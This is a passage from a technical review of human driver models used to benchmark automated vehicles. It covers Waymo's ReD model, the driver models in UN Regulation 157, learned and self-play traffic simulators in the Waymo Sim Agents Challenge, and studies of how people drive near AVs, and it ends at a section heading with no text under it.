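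Waymo responded in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. It said the second figure came from a peer-reviewed model, which it did not name. The model seems more likely to be NIEON than ReD, because ReD had not yet appeared in a journal. Schumann and colleagues also point out that their model, ReD, still lacks a threshold for noticing sideways motion, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

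A very small difference in when the drivers brake accounts for the difference between 6 and 14 mph. If both braked at 7 m/s², the Waymo car began braking about 3.6 metres before the child and the modelled human about 1.3 metres before. At 17 mph, a car covers the 2.3 metres between these points in 0.3 seconds. The lower speed still benefits the child, since a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6.

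According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, an AV safety researcher, objected that a careful human would have slowed down earlier amid the school drop-off or taken another route. The article also reports criticism from Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, who asked Waymo to release video showing what the child was doing beforehand. NHTSA planned to investigate whether the car had been cautious enough for a school zone.

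The same figures give Koopman's objection considerable force. Suppose a driver with the modelled human's reaction time and braking had approached at 12 mph instead of 17. This driver would have travelled less far while reacting and needed less distance to brake, and would have stopped before reaching the child if the modelled reaction time was longer than about a third of a second, as human reaction times in traffic normally are. This doesn't show that a careful person would have been driving at 12 mph. But a benchmark that starts at the AV's own speed can't settle that question, and here the approach speed mattered more than the reaction time.

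### The drivers in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have benchmark drivers too. UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on highways. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), it was the first regulation for a system that takes over the whole driving task for part of a journey. It requires the system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human, and includes two driver models to help decide which crashes such a person could prevent.

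"Careful" and "competent" can conflict. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as driving skilfully when a situation becomes critical. It also warns that too careful a reference driver would make AVs overly conservative.

Both models only brake, and both are much simpler than ReD. In the case of a car cutting in from the next lane, the regulation's "performance model 1" works by fixed thresholds:

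1. The driver ignores the other car until it has moved more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane.
2. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. If the time to collision is under two seconds by then, the driver brakes, reaching 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds.

The delay is the same however suddenly the other car moves. If a car 1.8 metres wide drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second in a 3.5-metre lane, it is 10 centimetres over the line when the reference driver is ready to brake. If it cuts in at 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over by then.

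"Performance model 2" uses fuzzy logic, which rates danger by degree instead of as a yes or no. It predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross and brakes in proportion to the threat, at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and up to 6 m/s² if a crash seems imminent.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models on 38 near-crashes in which a car had cut in. The recordings come from SHRP2, a study that monitored more than 3,000 American volunteers as they drove. The researchers removed each volunteer's braking, kept their car at its previous speed, and let the models take over. Without braking, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a crash.

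| Compared with the real driver | Fixed thresholds | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Never braked, no crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

All three crashes involved cars that moved sideways quickly, as one would expect from the fixed delay. The fuzzy model instead braked too readily, once for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the threshold model is neither competent nor careful and that the fuzzy model may be too careful. An AV could match the threshold model and still crash where ordinary people did not. The fuzzy model might classify as preventable some crashes that no human could have prevented, which would hold AVs to a stricter standard than the regulation intends.

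The sample favours the human drivers, because a near-crash is by definition a case where the driver avoided a crash. Olleja and colleagues had also excluded distracted drivers and those who steered to safety. The models could therefore match the humans' crash record but not improve on it. The finding about late braking is still damaging, since a competent driver should at least avoid crashes that real drivers avoided, and two thirds of the drivers in this sample were under 35. Neither model accounts for urgency, and Olleja and colleagues recommend considering NIEON's approach, in which the response time depends on how quickly the danger develops. ReD's response time also depends on this, but Schumann and colleagues did not test ReD on cut-ins.

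### A benchmark from the company it judges

ReD has 26 main settings. Schumann and colleagues took 12 from earlier work and adjusted 13 by hand, usually after trying only three or four values. The results depend heavily on two settings, the cost of a collision and λ, which controls how fast surprise builds up. In the incursion and intersection tests, a slightly higher λ made the response times more accurate but the outcomes less accurate. All simulated drivers share the same settings, which probably explains why their response times vary less than people's.

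The other car in these tests follows a fixed path, and the modelled driver assumes that it won't react to anything the driver does. That assumption is reasonable for the last two seconds before a crash, but it rules out honking, flashing headlights or nudging forward to see whether the other driver will yield. Two ReD drivers at the slip road would each treat the other as an obstacle whose future movement is uncertain. The researchers list reactive drivers and deeper reasoning about others as future work.

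It is also unclear what sort of human the benchmark represents. Waymo calls ReD "careful and competent", but the researchers adjusted it to behave like ordinary participants in experiments, including those who crashed. It describes what attentive people tend to do in an emergency, which may be less than the public expects of a driverless car.

Waymo has an interest in the answer. It employed four of the seven researchers, paid TU Delft for part of the work, and has patent applications that may cover some of the techniques. Engström, one of the four, also co-authored the Leeds experiment. None of this shows that the results are biased, and the model did well in the Guelph experiment without further adjustment, which gives some protection against bias. But a company that can choose λ or the number of plans can make its own test easier. Industry involvement is not unique to Waymo. The UN regulation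 gives no reasons for the numbers in its threshold model, and Olleja and colleagues had to look for some of the background in a report by Japan's car manufacturers' association.

Waymo presented openness as part of the answer when it announced ReD. It has released the research code and says it is working with regulators and standards bodies to agree on how to use such models. The licence allows research, teaching and published comparisons but no commercial use, so a rival developer would probably need separate permission to test its own product with the code. Outside researchers can now change the settings and see how much the pass mark changes, although they can't tell from the release which settings Waymo uses internally.

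Waymo also says that ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts altogether, which is what Koopman found missing. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* presented an earlier active inference model of routine driving, including how people adapt when something blocks their view. But the three published comparisons between ReD and human drivers all begin with another car doing something dangerous. To answer Koopman, researchers would have to compare how fast ReD passes a queue of cars outside a school with how fast careful people do.

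## Traffic agents learned from data and from self-play

Schumann and colleagues adjusted half of ReD's settings by hand and programmed the relevant traffic rule separately for each situation. The main alternative is to train a neural network to drive, either on recordings of real traffic or by driving among copies of itself. The best of these networks closely match the statistics of recorded traffic, but in scenes chosen to bring them into conflict with an AV, they cause about one collision per seven scenes.

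### Thirty-two futures for one scene

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the main public test of learned traffic agents, a competition run by Waymo. An entry receives a map, the state of the traffic lights, and about one second of recorded movement for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It must simulate the next eight seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, 32 times for each of about 44,500 scenes. Entrants run the simulations themselves and upload the resulting paths.

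Each entry simulates 32 futures because the recording shows only one of the ways the traffic could have developed. A driver who waited might have gone on another day, so a simulator in which this driver sometimes goes isn't necessarily wrong. The organisers therefore ask how probable the recorded future would be if traffic behaved as it does in the simulations.

Entrants must also simulate the AV, using a separate component that others could replace with different AV software. But entrants supply this component themselves, so the competition never tests their traffic agents against an AV they haven't seen. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that testing entries against independent AVs would be valuable.

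### How the realism score works

The score compares simulated and recorded traffic on features that include speed, acceleration, turning, distance to the nearest object, time to collision, collisions and leaving the road. The rules on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page now also include running a red light. For each road user and feature, the scoring program sorts the simulated values into bins and adds 0.1 to the count in every bin so that no bin's share is zero. It then looks up the share in the bin where the recorded value falls.

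If a simulated car collides in 2 of the 32 futures and the recorded car didn't collide, the simulated car's collision score is the smoothed share of futures without a collision, (30 + 0.1) / (32 + 0.2) = 0.935.

Speed changes over time, so the program pools the values from all the simulated moments. Say there are only three speed bins, and the simulated car is slow half the time, at medium speed a quarter of the time and fast a quarter of the time. At four recorded moments, the real car was slow, slow, medium and medium. Ignoring the added 0.1, its speed score is the geometric mean of the four shares:

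(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25)^(1/4) = 0.354

The overall score is a weighted average. In 2023, collisions and leaving the road counted twice as much as the other features. If the score included only collisions and speed, this car would get (2 × 0.935 + 0.354) / 3 = 0.741.

Even a perfect simulation scores below 1. If the simulated car had been slow half the time and at medium speed the other half, exactly like the real one, its speed score would have been 0.5. Montali and colleagues submitted the recording itself as all 32 futures and got a score of 0.722, which they consider a practical upper limit for the 2023 version.

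Pooling also removes the order of events. The speed score is the same whether the real car slowed from medium to slow or sped up from slow to medium, so a simulated driver can brake after a conflict instead of before it without lowering its speed score. Time to collision and distance to other cars reveal some of these errors, but the program pools those values too.

### The leading scores

The winner of the 2023 competition, MVTE, scored 0.645, which is 89% of the recorded driving's score. It scored almost as high as the recording on changes in turning speed (0.481 against 0.489) but much lower on distance to the nearest object (0.383 against 0.485). Its cars individually moved much like real ones, but the distances they kept from others were less realistic.

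Most newer entries work like language models. SMART, which won in 2024, predicts each road user's next movement from a fixed vocabulary of short movements, as a language model predicts the next word. It learns to imitate recorded movements by assigning them higher probability. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the scores of earlier entries with the 2025 weights, assuming that every simulator obeyed red lights perfectly.

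| Simulator | How it learns | Score, 2025 weights |
|---|---|---|
| RLFTSim | imitation, then reinforcement learning with the score as reward | 0.7867 |
| TrajTok, winner in 2025 | imitation with an improved vocabulary of movements | 0.7861 |
| CAT-K | imitation, then correction of its own simulated driving | 0.7856 |
| SMART, small version | imitation | 0.7755 |
| MVTE, winner in 2023 | imitation, with practice in simulation | 0.7469 |

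*AutoWorld* (2026) reports 0.7865 with imitation alone. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for the rule-based simulator SUMO on the 2024 version.

MVTE's score rose from 0.645 to 0.7469 without any change in its driving, because Waymo had changed which features count and how it measures speed, acceleration and collisions. The score of the recorded driving must have changed too, so the old limit of 0.722 no longer applies, and exceeding it doesn't mean that simulated traffic has become more realistic than real traffic. Ahmadi and colleagues don't include the recording in their table, so it can't show how much room for improvement is left.

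The differences at the top of the leaderboard are also tiny. RLFTSim leads TrajTok by 0.0006, while the standard error of RLFTSim's score on Waymo's validation scenes is about 0.0003. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that scores may have levelled off partly because of flaws in the measure. Waymo announced no formal competition for 2026 on its *Challenges* page, though the leaderboard stays open.

RLFTSim trains directly on the score. Because the score belongs to a group of futures, RLFTSim calculates each future's contribution by leaving it out and rescoring the rest. Suppose a group of four scores 0.70 without the first future, 0.72 without the second, 0.71 without the third and 0.75 without the fourth, an average of 0.72. The first future earns a reward of 0.72 − 0.70 = 0.02, because the score without it is below that average. The fourth earns 0.72 − 0.75 = −0.03.

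When the researchers instead rewarded drivers only for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, the realism score on the validation scenes fell from 0.7804 to 0.7786, so safer traffic isn't always more realistic. Montali and colleagues make a similar point about entries that searched for futures without collisions, noting that real traffic includes distracted drivers and close calls. They add that Waymo's recordings contain few such events, so a network trained on those recordings can learn little about how people make serious mistakes.

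### When every driver is a copy

Self-play needs no recordings of how people drive. Every car in the simulation uses the same policy, and all the cars learn together from their rewards. Li and colleagues trained their highway drivers one level at a time, among cars whose policy was fixed. In self-play, the other cars start by driving almost at random and improve at the same rate as the learner.

Programs have become superhuman at chess and Go through self-play, in which copies of one program play each other. In those games one side's gain is the other's loss, but drivers also have to coordinate. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that self-play can settle on "alien" conventions, which work well among the copies but not with people. A driver rewarded only for reaching a destination safely might learn to drive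 there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

The slip-road game shows how this can happen even when the reward describes what people want. Both of its lopsided equilibria give one driver 10 points and the other 6, so the rewards don't favour the human convention that the motorway goes first. If the copies happen to learn that the slip road goes first, they merge without trouble as long as they meet only each other. But a person on the motorway who expects priority also goes, and the two cars collide. More training among copies wouldn't correct this, because each copy is already choosing the best response to the others.

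Designers can use the reward to rule out unwanted conventions. Apple's GIGAFLOW (2025) produced cautious, natural-looking driving from large-scale self-play, but according to Cornelisse and colleagues it needed nine individually tuned reward terms. It also used domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions at random during training. Cornelisse and colleagues consider this approach laborious and brittle. One of them, Eugene Vinitsky, had also worked on GIGAFLOW.

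### Half an hour of recorded driving

Cornelisse and colleagues keep the reward simple and add a small amount of recorded driving instead. A driver earns 1 point for reaching its destination, loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and gets nothing otherwise. Training has two stages:

1. A network learns to imitate a sample of recorded driving, between 10 minutes and 30 hours long. The researchers then freeze this network and call it the anchor.
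2. A new policy learns by self-play, with a penalty for choosing differently from the anchor in the situations it encounters.

The penalty is a constant multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

divergence = sum over actions of h × ln(h / p)

Here h is the anchor's probability for an action and p is the new policy's. If the anchor brakes 70% of the time and otherwise keeps its speed, a policy that brakes 10% of the time has a divergence of 1.03, and one that brakes 60% of the time has a divergence of 0.02. The policy can therefore depart a little from the anchor with almost no penalty, and it can depart a lot where this prevents a crash.

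Self-play requires far more driving than anyone could record. An earlier attempt used a simulator that ran at 2,000 steps per second, and 140 million steps took five days. GPUDrive (2024), which runs on graphics processors, reached a million steps per second. Cornelisse and colleagues then used PufferDrive, a later simulator from some of the same researchers. They trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

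They tested the drivers in 10,000 new scenes, first among replayed cars and then among copies of themselves. Among replayed cars, they counted only collisions that were the tested driver's fault. For comparison, they also tested CAT-K's version of SMART, which was trained on all 52 days of Waymo's recordings.

| Driver | Recorded driving used | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | Collisions among copies |
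|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% |

Half an hour of recordings was enough to produce most of the improvement among replayed cars. With the anchor, drivers took 6.4 seconds on average to finish their trips instead of 3.8, left larger gaps and yielded more at intersections. Self-play alone trains drivers to arrive as soon as possible, because later rewards count for less. People mostly want to arrive in reasonable time, which Cornelisse and colleagues describe as satisficing. Siebinga and colleagues used the same term for drivers who keep to a plan that is good enough.

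Half an hour of data raised the driver's score on Waymo's realism measure from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data didn't raise it further. The imitation model scored higher, at 0.755, but had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the driver anchored to half an hour of data.

The tests support a narrower conclusion than that the new drivers are "human-like". Because the replayed cars can't respond, the tests show how well the new drivers fit in around people's recorded movements, not whether people would understand them. The anchor may also be less human than its name suggests. It was trained only on the path of the self-driving car that made each recording, because that car's data are usually the most accurate. If software was driving the car, the anchor learned partly from an AV.

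The remaining collision rate is also high. A driver that causes a collision in 0.7% of nine-second scenes would cause one about every 21 minutes. Some of these collisions might not happen if the other cars could brake, but the driver would still have to improve a great deal before we could learn anything about real traffic from its crash rate.

### Levels of reasoning inside a network

The learned drivers described so far are not built on an explicit theory of how people think, but other researchers have built bounded reasoning into the network or its training. GameFormer, which Huang, Liu and Lv published in 2023, predicts traffic with a series of decoding layers arranged as levels of reasoning. The first layer predicts each road user's path without using predictions for the others. Each later layer revises the paths using the previous layer's predictions for everyone else. But the layers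 are steps in one calculation and are fitted to recordings together, so a good prediction from the second layer is not evidence that people reason two steps ahead.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) use reasoning levels more literally in *CHARMS*. They train simulated highway drivers level by level, as Li and colleagues did, then adjust them to match recorded driving. They stop at level 2, citing Camerer, Ho and Chong's finding that people average 1.5 steps of reasoning.

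There are eight kinds of level-2 driver, each combining a preference for speed or safety with one of four attitudes to others, from competitive to altruistic. The researchers represent the attitude with an added reward based on how much a driver's action lets the cars behind accelerate. Level-1 drivers are rewarded only for their own outcomes. The two levels therefore differ in their rewards as well as their depth of reasoning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

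In the second stage, the networks learn from the HighD recordings of German highways. Real drivers often accelerate and change lanes at the same time, but the simulated drivers can do only one at a time, so the researchers label each recorded action with probabilities. If a driver accelerates at the average rate while moving at three times the average sideways speed, the label is 25% acceleration and 75% lane change. A penalty for differing too much from the original network helps the simulated drivers keep their different styles.

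Wang and colleagues tested one of these drivers among 20 cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, in 1,800 runs of 20 seconds.

| Driver under test | Collision rate | Share of time under 3 s from a collision |
|---|---|---|
| CHARMS, fast and self-interested | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| Imitation of recordings | 2.2% | 37.1% |
| Older level-k, no recordings | 2.3% | 48.7% |

The CHARMS driver was much safer than the other two learned drivers. It drove slightly faster than the imitation driver but 9% slower than the older level-k driver, which may explain part of the safety difference between those two level-k drivers. It was trained for traffic made up of level-1 drivers, yet it did well among cars that weren't. That ability is useful in an AV controller, but it gives little evidence about whether real drivers reason at level 2.

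To fill a simulator with varied traffic, the researchers mix the eight styles at random. They draw the attitudes from a Poisson distribution, citing the cognitive hierarchy of Camerer, Ho and Chong. In that theory, however, the Poisson distribution describes how many steps of reasoning people take, and here every driver in the mixture reasons at level 2. The experiments behind the theory give no reason to expect altruism to follow the same distribution.

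The mixed traffic matched HighD more closely than four other kinds of simulated traffic, both in speeds while following another car and in distances during lane changes. It was also the only traffic in which a car using the Intelligent Driver Model came within three seconds of a collision. The match with HighD is less impressive because the researchers had already adjusted the drivers to that dataset. They also compared only the overall distributions of speed and distance, which can agree even when the wrong simulated driver yields.

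### Mistakes that an average hides

Srinivasan and colleagues drew attention to this kind of problem in *Beyond RMSE*. The title refers to root mean square error, a common measure of how far predicted positions are from recorded ones. Most driving is easy to predict, so a model can have a small average error and still get the few seconds of a conflict wrong.

Cornelisse and colleagues found such a difference when they picked out the 200 most difficult scenes. The at-fault collision rate of the drivers with an anchor rose from about 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Some of these collisions were practically unavoidable because a replayed car cut in abruptly, but the average over all scenes did not show how much worse the drivers did in a conflict.

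Some errors arise because the recording car's sensors missed something. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, give the example of a car that brakes for an obstacle hidden from those sensors. The recording shows a car stopping for no apparent reason, and a network trained on it may learn to stop on a clear road. In their tests, CAT-K had a realism score of 0.7647 but a collision rate of 4.7% and an off-road rate of 12.5%. CAT-K scored 0.7856 in the table by Ahmadi and colleagues and 0.755 in the self-play study. Differences in testing can change a score by far more than the 0.0006 between RLFTSim and TrajTok.

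Their remedy is a second network that rates each possible action with the whole scene in view. The simulator then adjusts its original probabilities:

new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(β × rating)

Suppose the simulator gives a 60% probability to stopping on a clear road and 40% to continuing. With invented ratings of 0.2 for stopping and 0.9 for continuing, and a β of 2, the probability of continuing rises to 73%. If the old probabilities were equal, this would be the quantal response formula, with β as the sharpness. The researchers report 31% fewer collisions and 33% fewer traffic violations, but they use the formula to correct the network and don't present it as a theory of how people choose.

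### An AV that leaves the recording

A network that drives well in every recorded scene may still respond poorly to a new AV. Zhang and colleagues tested learned traffic on the same 2,636 scenes they had used to show the failure of replay. In the usual test, the network controls both the AV and the cars around it, so it can coordinate them. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a test in which the AV followed a path the network didn't control. The table counts only collisions that were the other cars' fault.

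| Traffic | Collisions per 100 scenes, network controls AV | Collisions per 100 scenes, AV leaves recording |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | – | 98.3 |
| CTG | 25.3 | 62.0 |
| MTR | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| SMART | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| CAT-K | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| TrajTok | 1.0 | 14.1 |

All the learned models did better than replay, but SMART, CAT-K and TrajTok had 11 to 15 times as many collisions when they no longer controlled the AV. Part of the increase occurred because the AV's paths were chosen to create conflicts and the AV never braked to avoid them. The difference between CTG and MTR is harder to explain this way. CTG stayed closer to the recorded paths, with an average error of 1.9 metres against MTR's 2.5, but collided more than four times as often once the AV left its recorded path.

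Replanning more often can also lower a simulated driver's realism score while improving its reactions to the AV. In the 2023 competition, one simple entry scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second, but only 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second, because small errors accumulated with each new plan. Zhang and colleagues found that replanning more than once a second generally helped simulated drivers react to the AV, since they noticed sooner what it was doing. Developers who tune a simulator for the realism score may therefore make its drivers slower to respond to the AV.

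Fewer collisions don't show that simulated drivers react as people do. A simulated driver who brakes hard whenever an AV does something unusual would do well in this test, and an AV developed among such drivers might learn to push in. Waymo's recordings contain people's reactions only to what the recording cars actually did. When Zhang and colleagues send the AV down a different path, there is no human reaction to compare with the simulated one. Researchers could collect such reactions by putting people in linked driving simulators, as Siebinga and colleagues did for merging, and having the AV follow the same altered paths.

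## How people drive near real automated vehicles

Several studies have found that people on real roads follow AVs more closely than other cars or push in front of cautious ones. A driver model fitted to human-only traffic, like those compared with the two Californian highways, assumes that people treat an AV like any other car. Most of the differences in behaviour are small, however, and some would appear even if drivers hadn't changed how they drive.

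People could drive differently near an AV because they recognise it and believe, for example, that it always brakes in time. They could have learned from earlier encounters how AVs behave. Or they could be reacting to its unusually smooth driving without noticing that it drives itself. Real AVs usually look and move differently from other cars, so recordings mix these causes. To separate them, researchers have to change a car's appearance without changing how it drives, or the reverse.

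### A Cadillac labelled "self-driving"

*Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment for NHTSA in which researchers took a 2018 Cadillac on 48 trips around a loop of Maryland highways. The car looked ordinary on some trips, and on others it had "self-driving" lettering, a pod on the roof, and an illuminated sign reading "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". A researcher always sat at the wheel and drove by hand on half of the trips, at up to 5 mph over the speed limit. On the other half, a driver-assistance system steered and kept to the limit while the researcher's hands stayed out of sight.

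A second researcher, in the back seat, watched 3,758 drivers pass. Radar and a camera-based sensor detected tailgating (staying less than a second behind for at least 20 seconds) and close cut-ins (leaving a gap of less than 0.6 seconds).

| | Ordinary look | "Self-driving" look |
|---|---|---|
| Passing drivers who looked for over two seconds | 2.9% | 29.6% |
| Passing drivers who moved a lane further away | 2.5% | 4.8% |
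| Following drivers who tailgated | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| Cars entering the lane that cut in closely | 11.8% | 13.5% |

Drivers took 5.5 to 6 seconds on average to pass the labelled car, compared with about 4.5 seconds for the ordinary one. The differences in tailgating and cut-ins could be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect of the labels on either. The true share of close cut-ins could be anywhere from 2 percentage points lower to about 5 points higher with the labels.

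The labelled car was also unusual, and people in 28 passing cars seemed to photograph it. Comparing the two signs removes most of the effect of this novelty, because the car otherwise looked the same. 9.8% of followers tailgated when the sign read "Automation ON", and 14.1% did when it read "Automation OFF". This suggests that people respond to what they believe about a car, but if they were exploiting the automation, they would have tailgated more when it was on. Jenness and colleagues tested more than twenty comparisons at the 5% level, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

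The study provides little evidence about the effect of smoother motion, because the two driving styles also differed in speed. It provides none about learning, because the researchers drove in 2019, when nobody was testing AVs in the region, and almost everyone they met was seeing a "self-driving" car for the first time.

### Following a car that looks automated

*Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) reports a simulator experiment in which 47 participants drove the same route four times, once with each combination of vehicle appearance and driving style. At the end of each drive, they followed a car along a single lane for nearly six minutes. The lead car's speed pattern did not depend on its appearance or assigned style. The styles differed only earlier in the route, where AVs kept strictly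 to the speed limit and to constant gaps. The experiment therefore tests the effects of beliefs based on appearance and of expectations formed over a few minutes of experience, but not immediate reactions to smoother motion.

The researchers fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to each drive. Drivers behind a car that looked like an AV wanted a standstill gap 1.3 metres shorter (1.6 metres in a variant of the model). The time gap they wanted while moving did not clearly change. With Treiber and colleagues' settings, a driver at 50 km/h wants a gap of about 24 metres, so a reduction of 1.3 metres matters mainly in queues.

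Even this effect is uncertain. The 1.3-metre reduction applies to a car that looked like an AV but had driven like a human earlier. For a car that both looked and drove like an AV, the estimates add up to a reduction of only about 0.3 metres, although the term responsible for the difference is imprecise. Participants also stopped more than 2 metres closer on their second and fourth drives than on their first, probably because they had got used to the simulator.

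Reddy and colleagues interpret the shorter gap as a sign of trust, since drivers who trusted AVs more tended to shorten it further. They also describe a field test by Zhao and colleagues in which people who believed in AVs followed a recognisable one more closely, while sceptics kept further back. Neither group changed its following distance when the AV was not recognisable. This is good evidence that drivers hold a separate belief about AVs. It also shows why an average effect can mislead. If half of drivers move closer and half hang back, the average gap may stay the same even though the traffic has changed.

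### Shorter gaps without changed drivers

Recordings of real AVs also show closer following. Reddy and colleagues report that Wen, Cui and Jian analysed Waymo's data and found an average gap of 2.23 seconds behind AVs and 2.38 seconds behind human-driven cars. *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* compared recordings by Lyft's AVs with NGSIM, the human-only collection that includes the two Californian highways, and found that gaps behind AVs were shorter and varied less.

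Drivers may leave shorter gaps behind AVs for reasons other than a change in their own behaviour. In *Beyond behavioural change*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024) used Lyft's data and simulation to test three such reasons: the recordings may have caught AVs and human-driven cars in different following situations, AVs may vary their driving less, and AVs may have different driving characteristics in general. They found that all three contributed to the shorter gaps.

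The Intelligent Driver Model shows how this can happen. At a steady speed well below the preferred one, its driver keeps a time gap of about

T + s₀ / v

With a T of 1.6 seconds and an s₀ of 2 metres, the time gap is 1.93 seconds behind a car travelling at 6 metres per second and 1.80 seconds behind one travelling at 10. If the recorded AVs travelled at the higher speed more often, the same driver would appear to follow them 0.13 seconds more closely, which is nearly the whole difference in Waymo's data.

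The mix of vehicles can have a similar effect. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study, drivers left longer gaps when there were more automated trucks on the road. The share of following time they spent less than a second behind another vehicle fell from 13.9% to 7.7%. This happened because they were more often behind a truck, and people leave more room behind trucks. The gaps they left behind cars did not detectably change, nor did the gaps they left behind trucks. Giving every simulated driver a longer preferred gap would therefore add a behavioural change that the study did not detect.

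People may also copy the traffic around them. Reddy and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by de Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij in which the AVs looked like other cars but kept shorter gaps. As the share of AVs rose from 0 to 100%, people's median gap fell from 2.09 to 1.35 seconds. In another experiment, by Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi, the unmarked AVs kept longer gaps, and people's average gap rose from 3 to 3.5 seconds on the main highway but fell near the on-ramps, possibly because of congestion. Participants in both experiments couldn't tell which cars were AVs, so beliefs about AVs can't explain these changes.

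### Pushing in front of a cautious car

Following an AV closely is different from taking its turn. Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, looked for the latter at intersections with stop signs on every approach. They found 2,609 conflicts, 864 in Waymo's recordings and 1,745 in Lyft's. For each, they calculated how hard the car that went second would have had to brake to stop before the point where the paths met:

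required braking = highest value of v² / 2d before the first car clears that point

Here v is the second car's speed and d is its distance from the point. For example, a car travelling at 5 metres per second and 20 metres away would need to brake at about 0.6 m/s².

| Went first, then second | Waymo, crossing | Waymo, merging | Lyft, crossing | Lyft, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, human | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
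| AV, human | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Human, AV | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that people took advantage of Lyft's cars more than Waymo's, probably because Lyft's drove more cautiously. In the last row, Lyft's cars had to brake harder than Waymo's, but only about as hard as a human driver whom another human had beaten to the intersection. By this measure, people took advantage of Lyft's cars no more than they did of one another, and of Waymo's less. All the averages are well below the 1.67 m/s² that Treiber and colleagues used for comfortable braking.

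Drivers who went ahead of a Lyft car had more often been on course to arrive second, which suggests that they sped up or refused to slow down. This is further evidence of exploitation. It also supports the idea that an AV's driving style matters, since both companies' cars were easy to recognise. But the cars also looked different and drove in different cities, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of style.

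The middle row shows that drivers who went through the intersection after an AV needed to brake harder than those who went after a human. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the AVs confused these drivers. Alternatively, some AVs may have taken longer to clear the intersection, so the next driver was already close by the time the AV had gone.

Cutting in is the equivalent, on faster roads, of taking someone's turn. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's AV with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the AV and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven cars. Among cut-ins at similar speeds, the difference was still 1.7 metres. But only 9.1% of gaps in front of the AV were under 5 metres, compared with 14.4% in front of the human-driven cars.

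They see possible exploitation, partly because drivers cutting in front of the AV had a larger speed advantage. But a faster car in front pulls away. At the median speed differences, the 7.58-metre gap would grow to 11.4 metres within two seconds and the 9.57-metre gap to 11.7, almost the same. The study also counts only the gaps people took, not those they refused, so it can't show that drivers accept smaller gaps in front of an AV. The measurements need checking too. The median smallest distance during these lane changes is 12.1 metres, which is longer than the median gap on entering the lane. The paper's own definitions rule this out.

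Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic*, changed the AV's driving style in a simulator and found that people were more likely to exploit conservative AVs. When people drove side by side with an aggressive AV, they became more passive, but their manoeuvres were riskier and left less time to a collision. The study can test the effect of an AV's style, though drivers may also learn during the session that they can push in front of a cautious AV.

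*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* tested how beliefs about AVs affect the way people drive near them. In a field test in the Netherlands, the researchers gave 18 people positive or negative information about AVs, then had them drive near a car disguised as one. According to Alhuraish and colleagues, participants accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when interacting with the supposed AV.

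Drivers who become more aggressive around AVs don't necessarily trust them more. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, drivers with an aggressive or moderate style felt more comfortable following a human-driven car than an AV. Yet Rahmani and colleagues, in their review of the same work, report that these were the drivers who became more aggressive around AVs. These drivers may have expected the AV to give way.

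### Why Waymo's cars are hit from behind less often

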